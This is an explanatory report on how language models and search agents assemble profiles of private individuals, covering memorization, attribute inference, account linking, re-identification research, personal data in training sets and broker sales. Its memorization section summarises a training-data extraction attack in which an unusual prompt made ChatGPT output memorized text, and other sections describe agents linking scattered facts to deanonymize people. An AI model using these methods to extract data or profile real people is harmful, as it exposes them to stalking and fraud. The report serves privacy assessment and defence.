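# Language models that build profiles of private individuals from scraped personal data

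## What a profile is and how a language model can build one

A profile is a collection of facts about one person, gathered from several sources and attached to that person's name or account. Companies sold profiles long before language models. In 1990 the software maker Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with the names, addresses, ages, household incomes and buying habits of about 120 million people in the United States, some of it inferred. They withdrew it in January 1991 after roughly 30,000 letters of protest. Nissenbaum (1998) recounts the episode in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* and adds that ordinary data trading had since gone far beyond it. Data brokers, which sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship, continue that trade today.

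Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, change who can compile a profile and how much it costs. Private individuals have the most to lose. They hold no public office and are not famous enough to justify general interest in their details. Their profiles are built from personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person, including facts that someone else has inferred.

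### Training, search and the agent's loop

A developer makes a language model by pretraining it on an enormous body of text, much of it scraped (copied automatically) from the web. A program has the model predict each fragment of text from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, the program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right fragment a little more likely. At the end, the weights encode grammar, general knowledge and some stretches of the training text. Storing training text in a form the model can reproduce is called memorization. If someone's phone number appeared often enough in the training text, the model may reproduce it on request, and the weights contain no separate entry for that person that someone could delete.

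A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but a chatbot connected to a search engine can use pages published later, even on the same day as the question. The software around the model sends the search engine a query and copies text from some of the results into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text, without any change to its weights.

An agent searches repeatedly by itself, reading the results, working out what is still missing and using what it has found to write the next query. For example, an employer's page might give a town, which narrows the search for a sports club, whose newsletter names a relative. The agent stops when it has an answer, gives up or reaches a limit on time or cost. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, report that ChatGPT's "deep research" agent found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's underlying code.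 This detail matters because websites use pets' names in security questions for lost passwords.

A fact can enter a profile by four routes:

- The model has memorized it.
- A chatbot or agent looks it up.
- The model infers it from something else, as when a person's slang and complaints about a tram line point to a city. This is attribute inference.
- The model links a second account to the same person, and everything on that account joins the profile. If the account was pseudonymous, the link is also a deanonymization.

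Mireshghallah and Li divide the field in much the same way, according to whether the model serves as a data store, a search engine, an inference engine or an agent, though they do not treat account linking separately. Of the 1,322 papers on AI privacy they examined from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 48.4% concerned leakage of training data, 5.8% concerned inference, and 0.2% (two or three papers) concerned the gathering of scattered public facts. They used a language model to sort the papers and checked only 50 by hand, so the small shares are rough, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. An auditor who follows the emphasis of this research will test for memorization and may miss the methods that need no memorized text.

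### Four harmless facts

Marta Lind is an invented example. Her running club's website lists her, with her nickname, in the group that meets at a park's north gate at 6.30 on Tuesdays and Thursdays. A clinic's staff page names her as the receptionist, on duty from nine to five except on Wednesday afternoons. In its newsletter, a primary school thanks her for helping at the Wednesday chess club, where her son plays. Someone with the same unusual nickname has reviewed a café as the best place for a coffee before the 8.10 train.

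None of these would trouble her much on its own, but together they let a stranger work out her weekly routine: the park at dawn on two known mornings, a particular platform at ten past eight, the clinic until five, and the school on Wednesdays. The stranger could also infer what no page states, that she probably lives near the café and is away from home on most weekdays from about eight until after five. An agent could look up the club, the clinic and the school, link the café review to her through the nickname, and infer her neighbourhood. If enough other sites had copied the staff page, the model might already have memorised it.

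Aggregation combines separately harmless facts into a profile that reveals more than any one source. Few facts are needed because people's routines are repetitive. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of mobile phone data, notes that a person's two most visited places are likely to be home and work, and the third a school or a shopping mall. In 1998, Nissenbaum illustrated aggregation with a man whom four strangers observe on one day. One sees his clothes, another sees him buy wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each stranger learns one fact and soon forgets it, but a privacy problem arises when one party collects all four and keeps them.

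### Public facts and the effort of finding them

All of Marta's facts were already public, but the work of finding them protected her. Lawyers call this practical obscurity. The Society of American Archivists traces the phrase to the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for a "rap sheet", its compiled record of one person's arrests, charges and convictions. The Court let the FBI refuse, even though the information was available elsewhere. A Department of Justice summary quotes the Court's finding of a strong privacy interest in "compiled computerized information". The ruling only interprets an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and it binds government agencies that hold files, not private individuals who use chatbots.

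Nissenbaum describes the same protection in everyday terms. A person who wanted someone's property or court records once had to travel to the office that held them and copy them out, and the effort kept most people away. Agents remove most of that effort. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) paid $1 to $4 per profile for searches that could take a human investigator hours, and they conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous accounts.

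Losing obscurity wrongs people only if they had some claim to it, and many deny that they did. Nissenbaum calls their case the "knock-down" argument. They argue that the facts are not intimate, that the person put them in plain view and cannot now take them back, and that stopping others from noting, combining or selling what they could freely see would restrict those others' liberty. On this view, anyone who walks through town in a red sweater has no complaint if people remember the sweater. American courts have often reasoned this way. In one 1992 case, a federal appeals court allowed tax agents to piece together documents that a suspect had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide and thrown away, despite this considerable effort to keep them obscure.

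She answers that people consent to particular flows of information, not to every later use. Shoppers accept that others in the queue will see what is in their trolley, but they have not agreed to let somebody record the contents, sell the record and model their behaviour from it. She points out that the law already separates exposing a thing from giving up control of it, which is the purpose of patents and copyright. Hartzog (2019), in *The Public Information Fallacy*, instead challenges the premise, arguing that "public" has no set definition in law or policy, so the label cannot settle what others may do.

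Nissenbaum's positive theory is contextual integrity, set out more fully in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004). It holds that information must be gathered and shared in ways that suit the context it came from and follow that context's norms of distribution. Mireshghallah and Li list five things to check: the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on. The school's newsletter tells other parents about Marta's Wednesdays as a way of thanking her. An agent that puts the same sentence into a summary of her week for a stranger has changed the recipient and the terms, and this is still a violation even though the newsletter was online. Such changes can contribute to a death. Nissenbaum recalls a murderer who traced an actress through driver's licence records, a case that helped bring about a federal law restricting the sale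 of those records.

Nissenbaum acknowledges a weakness in the theory. If the norms are only current habits, the objection to profiling will fade as people get used to it. She replies that the norms protect things of lasting value, such as a person's power to decide how close to let others come, but she does not fully explain which norms deserve that defence. The theory is useful to an assessor for spotting suspect flows of information, but less useful for settling disputes about them.

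### What the classical results measured

Research on how few facts are needed to single out a person is decades older than language models. The best-known estimate comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which used 1990 census summaries. It estimated that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) were probably the only person with their combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth. The share fell to 53% when town replaced postcode, and to 18% when county did.

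The danger comes from matching two lists. Sweeney bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It held the names, postcodes, sexes and birth dates of 54,805 people. Two sexes, five postcodes and a hundred years of birth dates allow 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 combinations, so most combinations match no one and many match only one voter. Someone with hospital records that omit names but include postcode, sex and birth date can then use the voter roll to find patients' names.

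Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. A simple calculation by hand gives a similar figure. If *n* people in a postcode share a sex and a birth year, and births are spread evenly over the year, the chance that nobody else in the group shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)^(*n*−1). For people under 50, the median group has about 200 members, which gives 58%. Golle could not explain why Sweeney's figure was different, though he suspected it was because the 1990 tables by postcode gave ages only in five-year bands. His 63% is the safer number because he published his method in enough detail for others to repeat, but Lermen and colleagues were still quoting 87% in 2026. Golle's most useful finding for anyone filling in a form is that the unique share falls to 0.2% if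 they give only their year of birth instead of the full date.

A person's tastes can identify them, as demographics can. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, without names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) ran simulations in which they took a few ratings from a subscriber's record, added errors, and tested whether an algorithm could find the record again. The algorithm gave more weight to obscure films, because a match on a popular film is weak evidence that two records belong to the same person. Given eight ratings, of which two could be wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, it identified 99% of records. Given two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it identified 68%. They also tried real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, and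 matched two people, which they presented as a proof of concept.

Movements are more distinctive still. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examines 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with location recorded by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four points of place and time singled out 95% of them. Blurring the data helped little, since by the paper's formula records ten times coarser are only about a fifth less unique. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people, though this extrapolates from one million and the proven lower bound is 22%. Critics had argued that uniqueness would vanish in larger datasets, and one estimated 1% for some 20 million people. The 2021 paper found that this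 critic's method gives the lowest possible answer, because it assumes every record is either unique or an exact copy of one other.

Apart from the two IMDb matches, these percentages all measure uniqueness, or how often a description fits only one person. To name that person, someone still needs a second source that contains both the name and the same facts.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well an attempt at naming or profiling succeeds. Precision is the share of the returned identifications or facts that are correct. Recall is the share of all findable identifications or facts that the tool correctly returns. Suppose an auditor scatters 20 facts about an invented person over a set of test pages, and an agent returns 10 facts, 8 of them correct. Its precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

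Sweeney's team achieved high precision but much lower recall when it tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of DNA and health data. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 volunteers had given their postcode, birth date and sex, and that the team put names to 241 of them. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as matches, while the Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* gives a range of 84–97%. At 97% precision, the team correctly named about 40% of the 579 volunteers. This recall is well below the 63% or 87% that one might expect from the uniqueness figures.

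Low recall is some comfort to the people a tool misses, but low precision puts others at risk because a wrong match can send a stalker to the wrong home. A tool can raise its precision by declining to answer when the evidence is weak. Precision also depends on what share of the people being searched for are on the list of possible matches, as Lermen and colleagues stress. A precision figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports that share. For example, a tool might correctly name 40% of the people who are on the list and wrongly name 5% of those who are not. With 500 people in each group, it makes 200 right identifications and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. With 100 on the list and 900 off it, the same tool makes 40 right identifications and 45 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 47%.

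### What an assessment has to answer

Anyone who sets out to measure a private individual's exposure needs answers to these questions:

- By which route did each fact arrive? Taking down a web page can end a look-up, but it leaves the model's weights as they were.
- How many facts are right, how many did the tool miss, and whom do the wrong ones describe?
- What did the profile cost in money, time and skill, and what did the model add to an hour with an ordinary search engine?
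- What could a hostile reader do with the whole that the separate pieces would not allow?
- Does the same test return less when the assessor repeats it after a removal?

The subject of every such test must either consent or be fictional. Testing a model on anyone else creates the kind of profile the test is meant to guard against and gives the person's name to the company that runs the model. Mireshghallah and Li report that, in September 2025, providers kept conversations for 30 days to ten years, depending on the user's settings and whether the user had clicked a feedback button.

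Academic researchers have not always kept to this rule. For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues left truly pseudonymous accounts on the forums Hacker News and Reddit alone. Their largest test of a searching agent used 338 Hacker News users who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, and the team removed the identifying details before the agent began. This careful compromise gave the team known answers to score against. But people who post a link to their LinkedIn page have not agreed to the agent's search, which is Nissenbaum's point about the supermarket trolley.

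Invented people don't appear in any existing model's training data, so testing what such a model has memorized requires real volunteers. Volunteers can also check the result. Narayanan and Shmatikov had strong statistical grounds for their two Netflix matches but could not confirm either one.

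## Tracing the personal data that models are trained on or can look up

An assessor tracing how a fact reached a model has to start with whoever held it first. A home address is a good fact to trace because someone who misuses it can do great harm, and in many places the local government publishes it.

### The journey of a home address

Suppose Marta Lind, the invented receptionist, buys a house in a county that puts property deeds online, including each buyer's name, the address and the price. A data broker copies the county's deeds in bulk and matches hers by name to other files, which add a phone number from a shop's customer list, an age from a voter roll and a relative from a previous address. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) describes how brokers combine public records with phone locations and tracking of people's web and app use, then add inferred scores.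 Brokers also scrape the web and buy data from one another, according to *SB 361* (2025), an analysis of a bill on broker registration by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Marta's record may therefore pass through several companies she has never heard of.

One of them runs a people-search site, where anyone can look up a named person's address, phone number and relatives. The address can spread from that page in two ways.

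A web page containing personal data reaches a model more slowly through training than through lookup. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and gives the copies away, saves the page in one of its periodic snapshots. Dataset curators extract the text, throw out pages that look like junk, remove duplicates and publish the rest, and a developer trains a model on it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, trace a similar path for images, from website to web archive to table of links to dataset to model. A copy at any of these stages can remain after the data is deleted from an earlier one. In 2023, Washington Post journalists found public records in C4, a widely used training set whose hundred largest sites included privately hosted copies of two states' voter rolls.

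A search-connected chatbot can get Marta's address faster, without being trained on it. A search engine indexes the people-search page, and the chatbot fetches the page when someone asks about her. This stops working once the page is gone, the search engine has deleted its stored copy and no other site shows the address.

Some records come from what people type into web forms, for example to get an insurance quote, rather than from a government office. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) traces this data. The researchers submitted controlled entries with realistic addresses through 105 such sites and recorded where the data went. They then bought "leads", the contact records of possible customers, to see what was being resold. An assessor can run a small version of this test by having a volunteer give each form a different email alias.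 If an alias turns up elsewhere, it identifies the form that leaked. Findings about this trade go out of date quickly, though. When the researchers repeated their web searches nine months later, only 45 of the 105 sites still came up.

### Counting personal data in open datasets

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so researchers count personal data in publicly downloadable datasets instead. Their counts depend heavily on which detection tool they use and whether anyone checked its output by hand.

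*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) gives the most careful recent count of personal information in text. The researchers searched the Pile, a 2020 collection of 383 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), using regular expressions, which are patterns such as "three digits, three digits, four digits". They used extra rules to discard placeholders, book numbers and impossible area codes. They then checked 250 detections of each type by hand and reduced the totals to account for false matches.

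| Type | Detections in the Pile | Expected to be real | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses (which identify devices) | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same, with country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Almost four in five of the strings flagged as phone numbers without a country code were something else. For instance, 2147483647, a constant common in computer code, looks like a Dallas number because it starts with 214, a Dallas area code. With only 250 checks, the 22% estimate for real numbers could be off by about five percentage points either way, so the real total could be anywhere from about 220,000 to 340,000. These figures cover only the detector's precision. Its recall is unknown because the team did not read the text it passed over. A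 real email address may also belong to a company's front desk rather than a private individual.

Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. It is mainly used to train image models, not chatbots, but Common Crawl is also a source for many text datasets. In April 2025 the team downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, used software to extract text from the images, and ran Microsoft's detector Presidio over the results. Presidio flagged addresses in about 370,000 captions and in the text of 1.4 million images. Many of its detections were false, so the team counted only those that people had confirmed by eye.

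For résumés, this checking removed most of the candidates. A keyword search found 3,770, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded and 805 were legible and apparently genuine. The team matched 168 of those to a person with a public online presence, requiring at least three shared details such as a job title, a city or a graduation year. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The paper's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that interval. It is cautious, since the keyword search missed some résumés and the count excluded people without a public profile. Of the 168 résumés, 112 gave a physical address, but only 11 clearly marked it as a home. That suggests about 11,000 home addresses in the whole dataset, though with so few cases the true number could easily be half or nearly double that.

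The C4 figures are newer but harder to interpret. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a paper about overwriting personal facts in a trained model, reports birthdays in 0.07% of C4's English text, email addresses in 0.04% and home addresses in 0.03%. It gives no detection method or error rate with these figures and does not specify the denominator for the percentages.

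The natural reading is a share of documents. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) gives 393 million documents for a version of C4 that skips one filter, the removal of pages containing words on a blocklist. The standard version is somewhat smaller, so the following slightly overstates the number of documents with a home address:

0.0003 × 393,000,000 ≈ 118,000

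But if the 0.03% is a share of the text, addresses take up about 92 million characters of C4's 305-gigabyte English version. At 50 characters each, that would be about 1.8 million addresses.

The Pile, which has about 33 real email addresses per million tokens, offers a rough way to choose between the two readings. At that rate, the 220 billion tokens of C4 would contain around 7 million addresses. Ha and colleagues' 0.04% means 157,000 documents on the first reading and, at about 25 characters per address, roughly 5 million email addresses on the second. The second is closer to the estimate from the Pile, although the Pile includes an archive of company emails that could raise its rate. So 118,000 is probably a low estimate of the addresses in C4, and one document, such as a page from a voter roll, can list hundreds of people.

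### Filters before training

Some developers remove such details before training. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it removed personal information from the training data "where feasible", but did not say what share it removed. Curators of open datasets disclose more, so others can check how well their filters work.

Curators mostly filter personal data with regular expressions because these are fast enough to run on so much text. Subramani and colleagues note that systems such as Presidio, which use a trained model, do slightly better but are impractical at this scale. Regular expressions work for data with a fixed format, such as email addresses. They can't tell a birthday from the date of a wedding or a football match, and street addresses are hard to match because their format varies by country and by writer. Even a developer who filters diligently can therefore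 leave in much of the personal data that a stalker or fraudster would want.

Even personal details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, are hard to detect automatically. Dolma's curators masked or removed personal details from the dataset, which was used to train the open model OLMo, with detectors from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a toolkit for counting and searching the contents of large datasets. When Subramani and colleagues tested those detectors on the Pile, the detectors missed phone numbers that began with the country code, and nearly everything they flagged as an ordinary phone number was something else. A filter built on them would delete many harmless part numbers and leave some real phone numbers in place.

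CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by blurring faces. In their test, the free algorithm they used found 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.8% for a commercial one. Hong and colleagues estimate that the free algorithm missed faces in at least 100 million images. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn the blurring off. The curators had warned that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset".

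Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl respects these requests, but CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, before many sites began to refuse AI crawlers. Text from a site that blocks crawlers can also be collected from copies on other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), researchers removed the pages of sites that block AI crawlers from a training set. They still found 50-token passages from those sites in the remaining data, including part of a New York Times article that another site had quoted. Similarly, an address copied by five people-search sites would remain if one of them allowed crawlers.

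Filtering still helps because it leaves fewer copies of personal data for the model to memorize. However, Hong and colleagues cite evidence that removing some personal data can lead a model to memorize more of what is left. If a developer says it "filters personal data", an assessor should ask which types it filters, with what precision and recall, and whether anyone measured the effect on the finished model.

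### Sales from brokers to AI developers

Developers can also buy personal data, and California's SB 361, which became law in October 2025, requires brokers to disclose such sales. A broker that sold Californians' personal information must register the following January with CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. On the form, it must now answer yes or no to whether, in the past year, it shared data with or sold data to a developer of a "GenAI system or model", which covers the makers of chatbots. Legislators first wrote "AI system or model" and later narrowed it, according to successive drafts published by CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks California bills. A broker that sells only to makers of, say, fraud-detection models can therefore answer no.

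About one in eighteen data brokers registered in California reports dealing with generative AI developers. CalPrivacy published the brokers' first answers about their buyers in March 2026, in a registry of more than 500 brokers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). A figure of 31 brokers out of 578, or 5.4%, has circulated since, while *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives 32. Both could be right on different days, because the registry changes. CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry* gives 6 July 2026 as its update date, and *Explaining data broker* (Rijo, 2026) counts 575 brokers on the state's platform for deletion requests in September. Stanford's 32 is safer to quote because it comes with a source and a date. Anyone can recount by downloading the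 registry as a spreadsheet, where columns V to Z hold the answers about buyers.

An assessor can learn very little about Marta from that share. The answers do not include which developers bought data, what they received, how many people it covered or what they did with it, and Stanford HAI notes that no rule requires such detail. The buyer may want text for training, but it may equally want sales contacts or a way to check customers' identities. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot startup that buys data for a shopping tool from a broker that tracks people near shops. The regulator leaves the broker to work out whether the startup counts as a developer.

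Some of the sellers are identifiable. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, listed 33 brokers that had reported dealing with buyers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Nine of them had also reported dealing with AI developers, including the credit-rating company Moody's, the investment database PitchBook and the media-monitoring firm Meltwater. None of these three is a people-search business. The list doesn't support the idea that AI developers mainly buy home addresses, though brokers that also sell to buyers in those four countries are not a representative sample.

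The answers may also be wrong. Within three days of the publication of EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), seven of the 33 brokers told the group that they had no such foreign buyers and had filled in the form incorrectly. Wrong "no" answers are harder to catch, because a company has little reason to announce them. CalPrivacy can fine a broker $200 for each day that an incorrect entry stays in the registry, and its staff have found some.

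Some brokers may be missing from the registry. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025) identified 291 that had registered in other states but apparently not in California. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that only 9% of 522 registered brokers fully met a related requirement to publish how many privacy requests they receive. They also found that the regulator had replaced blanks in the 2025 registry's request figures with zeros, so a zero could mean that a broker had received no requests or had left the field blank.

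Broker reporting has a more basic gap for home addresses. California's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, so a sale of only public property records may not count. The form asks whether a broker collects names, birth dates, postcodes, email addresses or phone numbers, but doesn't ask about street addresses. If a developer scrapes a people-search page for free, no broker has a sale to report.

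### Posts that go straight to an assistant

Some companies own both a social network and an AI model, so they can use the network's posts without a broker or a public crawl. X lets its assistant Grok search public posts while composing an answer, and also trains Grok on them unless the user opts out. Meta trains its models on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. Ha and colleagues list people's conversations with chatbots as another training source.

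An assessor therefore needs to ask a volunteer which platforms they use and how they have set the privacy options on each. Searching Common Crawl would reveal little about posts that a platform shows mainly to logged-in users. A setting that stops future training may not stop live search, so the volunteer needs to check both. Posts can also reach other developers through data brokers. EPIC's list of nine brokers includes Meltwater and Brandwatch, which monitor social media for their clients.

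### What a search of open data can establish

An assessor can directly search an open dataset for a volunteer's details. *What's In My Big Data?* provides tools for this and also measures how much of the text comes from each website. The largest source in C4 is Google's collection of patents, which supplies well under 1% of the text, so personal details can come from almost anywhere. The curators of LAION-5B, a predecessor of CommonPool, offered a search tool so that people could find their own images and ask to have them removed. The public site has since closed, but the code is still available.

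Hong and colleagues point out that such a tool works just as well for someone gathering information about another person. The assessor should therefore run searches on a local copy of the data instead of typing a name and address into someone else's website. The searches should cover spelling variants, former names and abbreviations, because a search for "12 Elm Street" will not find "12 Elm St".

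A match identifies the page that exposed the address and makes it more likely that other models built from the same crawl were trained on that page. It does not prove that any model memorized the address.

Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. C4 comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019, the Pile dates from 2020, and CommonPool's snapshots stop in 2022. If Marta bought her house in 2024, none of these datasets can link her to its address, but a model released in 2026 may have learned it from a later crawl, purchased data or a user's upload. Only the developer of a closed model can search its training data. An honest report would therefore read "not found in C4 under these five spellings" and leave open whether ChatGPT or Claude was trained on the address. The assessor can learn more only by testing those models directly.

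## Testing what a model has memorized about a private person

When a model gives a private person's address correctly, an assessor still has to determine whether the model had memorized it, inferred it from a clue in the question, or guessed it by luck.

### Three ways to recover a fact

Researchers define memorization by what it takes to make a model reproduce its training text. A passage is discoverably memorized if the model completes it word for word when given the exact words that preceded it in the training data. It is extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. Discoverable memorization gives a rough idea of how much the model has memorized, but only people with access to the training data can measure it. Extractable memorization is closer to what a stranger could obtain.

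Neither definition quite fits the question "Where does Marta Lind live?" *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds associative memorization, in which a tester recovers someone's details by giving the model something tied to that person, usually their name. The paper also uses "extractable" more narrowly, for details the model produces in response to a general request that names nobody, such as a request for a list of phone numbers. To test for discoverable memorization of Marta's phone number, a tester would give the model the text of the clinic's staff page up to the number, while an associative test would use only her name.

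### Repetition, size and context

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured what makes a model memorize by planting biographies of invented people in its training text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each biography gave nine details, such as a birthday and an email address, and the team inserted it 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because they assigned the number of copies at random, they could separate the effect of repetition from other factors, such as an unusually memorable name.

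The models recalled a biography better when the training data contained more copies of it. After only 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but accuracy fell sharply when the prompt gave only the name. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one, and the same number of copies led to weaker recall in the larger body of text. The finished model did not recall biographies that had appeared only in the first quarter of training, while those from the last quarter were easier to recover than those spread throughout.

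The threshold of sixteen copies does not carry over to commercial models. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger Hubble models were trained on, which should make it less likely to memorize a repeated address. But many commercial models also have far more than 8 billion parameters, which makes memorization more likely.

Wei and colleagues found that training on many paraphrases of a biography, instead of exact copies, made the 8-billion-parameter model better at answering from the name alone, at least at high repetition. This is the most worrying result for someone listed on several people-search sites. Developers often delete exact duplicates from training data as a precaution, but that would leave the paraphrases in place. The team also found that a model can memorize one fact from a document and miss another, so an assessor has to test each fact separately.

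Some companies then fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of text such as customer records. According to *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the amount of personal data that testers could extract afterwards varied with the language of the text. Fine-tuning consistently increased that amount in models below 4 billion parameters, but not in models of 8 to 12 billion. An assessor should therefore test the version that people use, in the languages they use.

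### Early extractions and the problem of clues

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, published by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues in 2021, was the first large demonstration that memorized text could be extracted from a well-known model. The researchers generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, ranked them by signs of memorization, and checked 1,800 of the likeliest. They found 604 passages of memorized training text, 16 of which gave contact details of private individuals. In 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, showed that an unusual prompt could make ChatGPT stop replying conversationally and output training text. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

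Both teams collected whatever personal data the models produced. This proves that models memorize personal data, but it provides little information about any particular person. Asking about a named person is more useful to an assessor, though the answers are harder to interpret because the question may give the model enough information to guess them. If everyone at Marta's clinic has an email address in the form firstname.lastname, anyone who knows her name and the clinic's web address can guess hers.

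Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to have part of the answer in the prompt. They defined overlap as the length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the answer, divided by the length of the answer. For example, if a prompt contains a fax number whose first nine digits match those of a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.9. They tested the mGPT models, whose training data is public, on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each item in training, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly produced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. It got almost no addresses right when the overlap was below 0.5. When the prompts were instead built around the person's name, the model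 produced 0.06% of the email addresses and under 0.01% of the phone numbers.

They conclude that earlier studies largely mistook the use of clues for memory. The evidence is strong for the models they tested, but it doesn't settle the question for others, because the largest mGPT is small by commercial standards and Hubble showed that larger models memorize more. An email address that contains its owner's name can also be both guessable and memorized, and an overlap score can't distinguish the two. How a stranger got her address makes no difference to Marta, but it matters to whoever tries to remove it, because a model may still guess the address after the memorized copy is deleted from its weights.

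### How much fame matters

A model's training data contains far more about famous people, so tests on them exaggerate the risk to everyone else. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measured the difference using 100 well-known and 100 less well-known people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The study compared the probability that each of 15 models assigned to a true fact, such as a birthplace, with the probabilities that model assigned to 100 false alternatives.

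A raw comparison would reward a model for guessing that someone with a Portuguese name was born in Lisbon. Staufer therefore gave each candidate answer this score:

score = gain from the person's name − average gain from similar-looking names

The "gain" is the increase in the answer's log probability when a name replaces the words "this person". If "Marta Lind" and a slightly altered spelling produce the same gain for a Swedish birthplace, the score is zero.

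A fact counted as memorized only if the true answer came first in all 11 wordings of the statement. By that rule, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of the facts about lesser-known people. Mistral-Small-24B had memorized 19.4% and 6.9%, and nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. When one correct wording was enough, Llama's rate for well-known people rose above 80%. An assessor who picks the rule after seeing the answers can therefore greatly change the reported rate. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, which few private individuals have.

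Adding other true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the scores in Staufer's test, but context helped a great deal in Hubble. This is probably because Hubble's context repeated the training text exactly, while Staufer's was newly written. An outside assessor rarely has the original text, so it makes sense to try each question both with and without context.

A more alarming result also comes from a test on famous people, which limits what it shows about private individuals. Ha and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.2 for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including actors, politicians and federal judges. They used ten machine-written prompts, each with an instruction not to search the internet. They report a "precise" birthday in 100% of cases, a "consistent" email address in 58% and a "consistent" home address in 54%.

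A model can repeat the same wrong address, so consistency doesn't show that an address is correct. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) found that many models kept giving "ambidextrous" as a person's handedness and "+1" as a phone number. The 54% would show leaked addresses only if the addresses matched the real ones. Birthdays counted as "precise" if they were complete dates, whether or not they were correct, though most were probably correct because the birthdays of actors and politicians are widely published. These results can't be used to estimate how much a model has memorized about a private person, such as a clinic receptionist.

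### Tests with ordinary people's names

The best evidence about private individuals comes from the same study by Staufer and Morehouse. They recruited 303 people in 19 EU countries, who entered their own full names in a web tool and each chose three of 50 personal facts to test on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The participants judged 45% of its top answers correct. This sounds high, but the rate varied enormously between facts:

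| Fact | People who tested it | Top answer right | Had seen or put it online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 51 | 27 |
| Native language | 56 | 43 | 37 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 39 | 18 |
| Place of birth | 39 | 15 | 13 |
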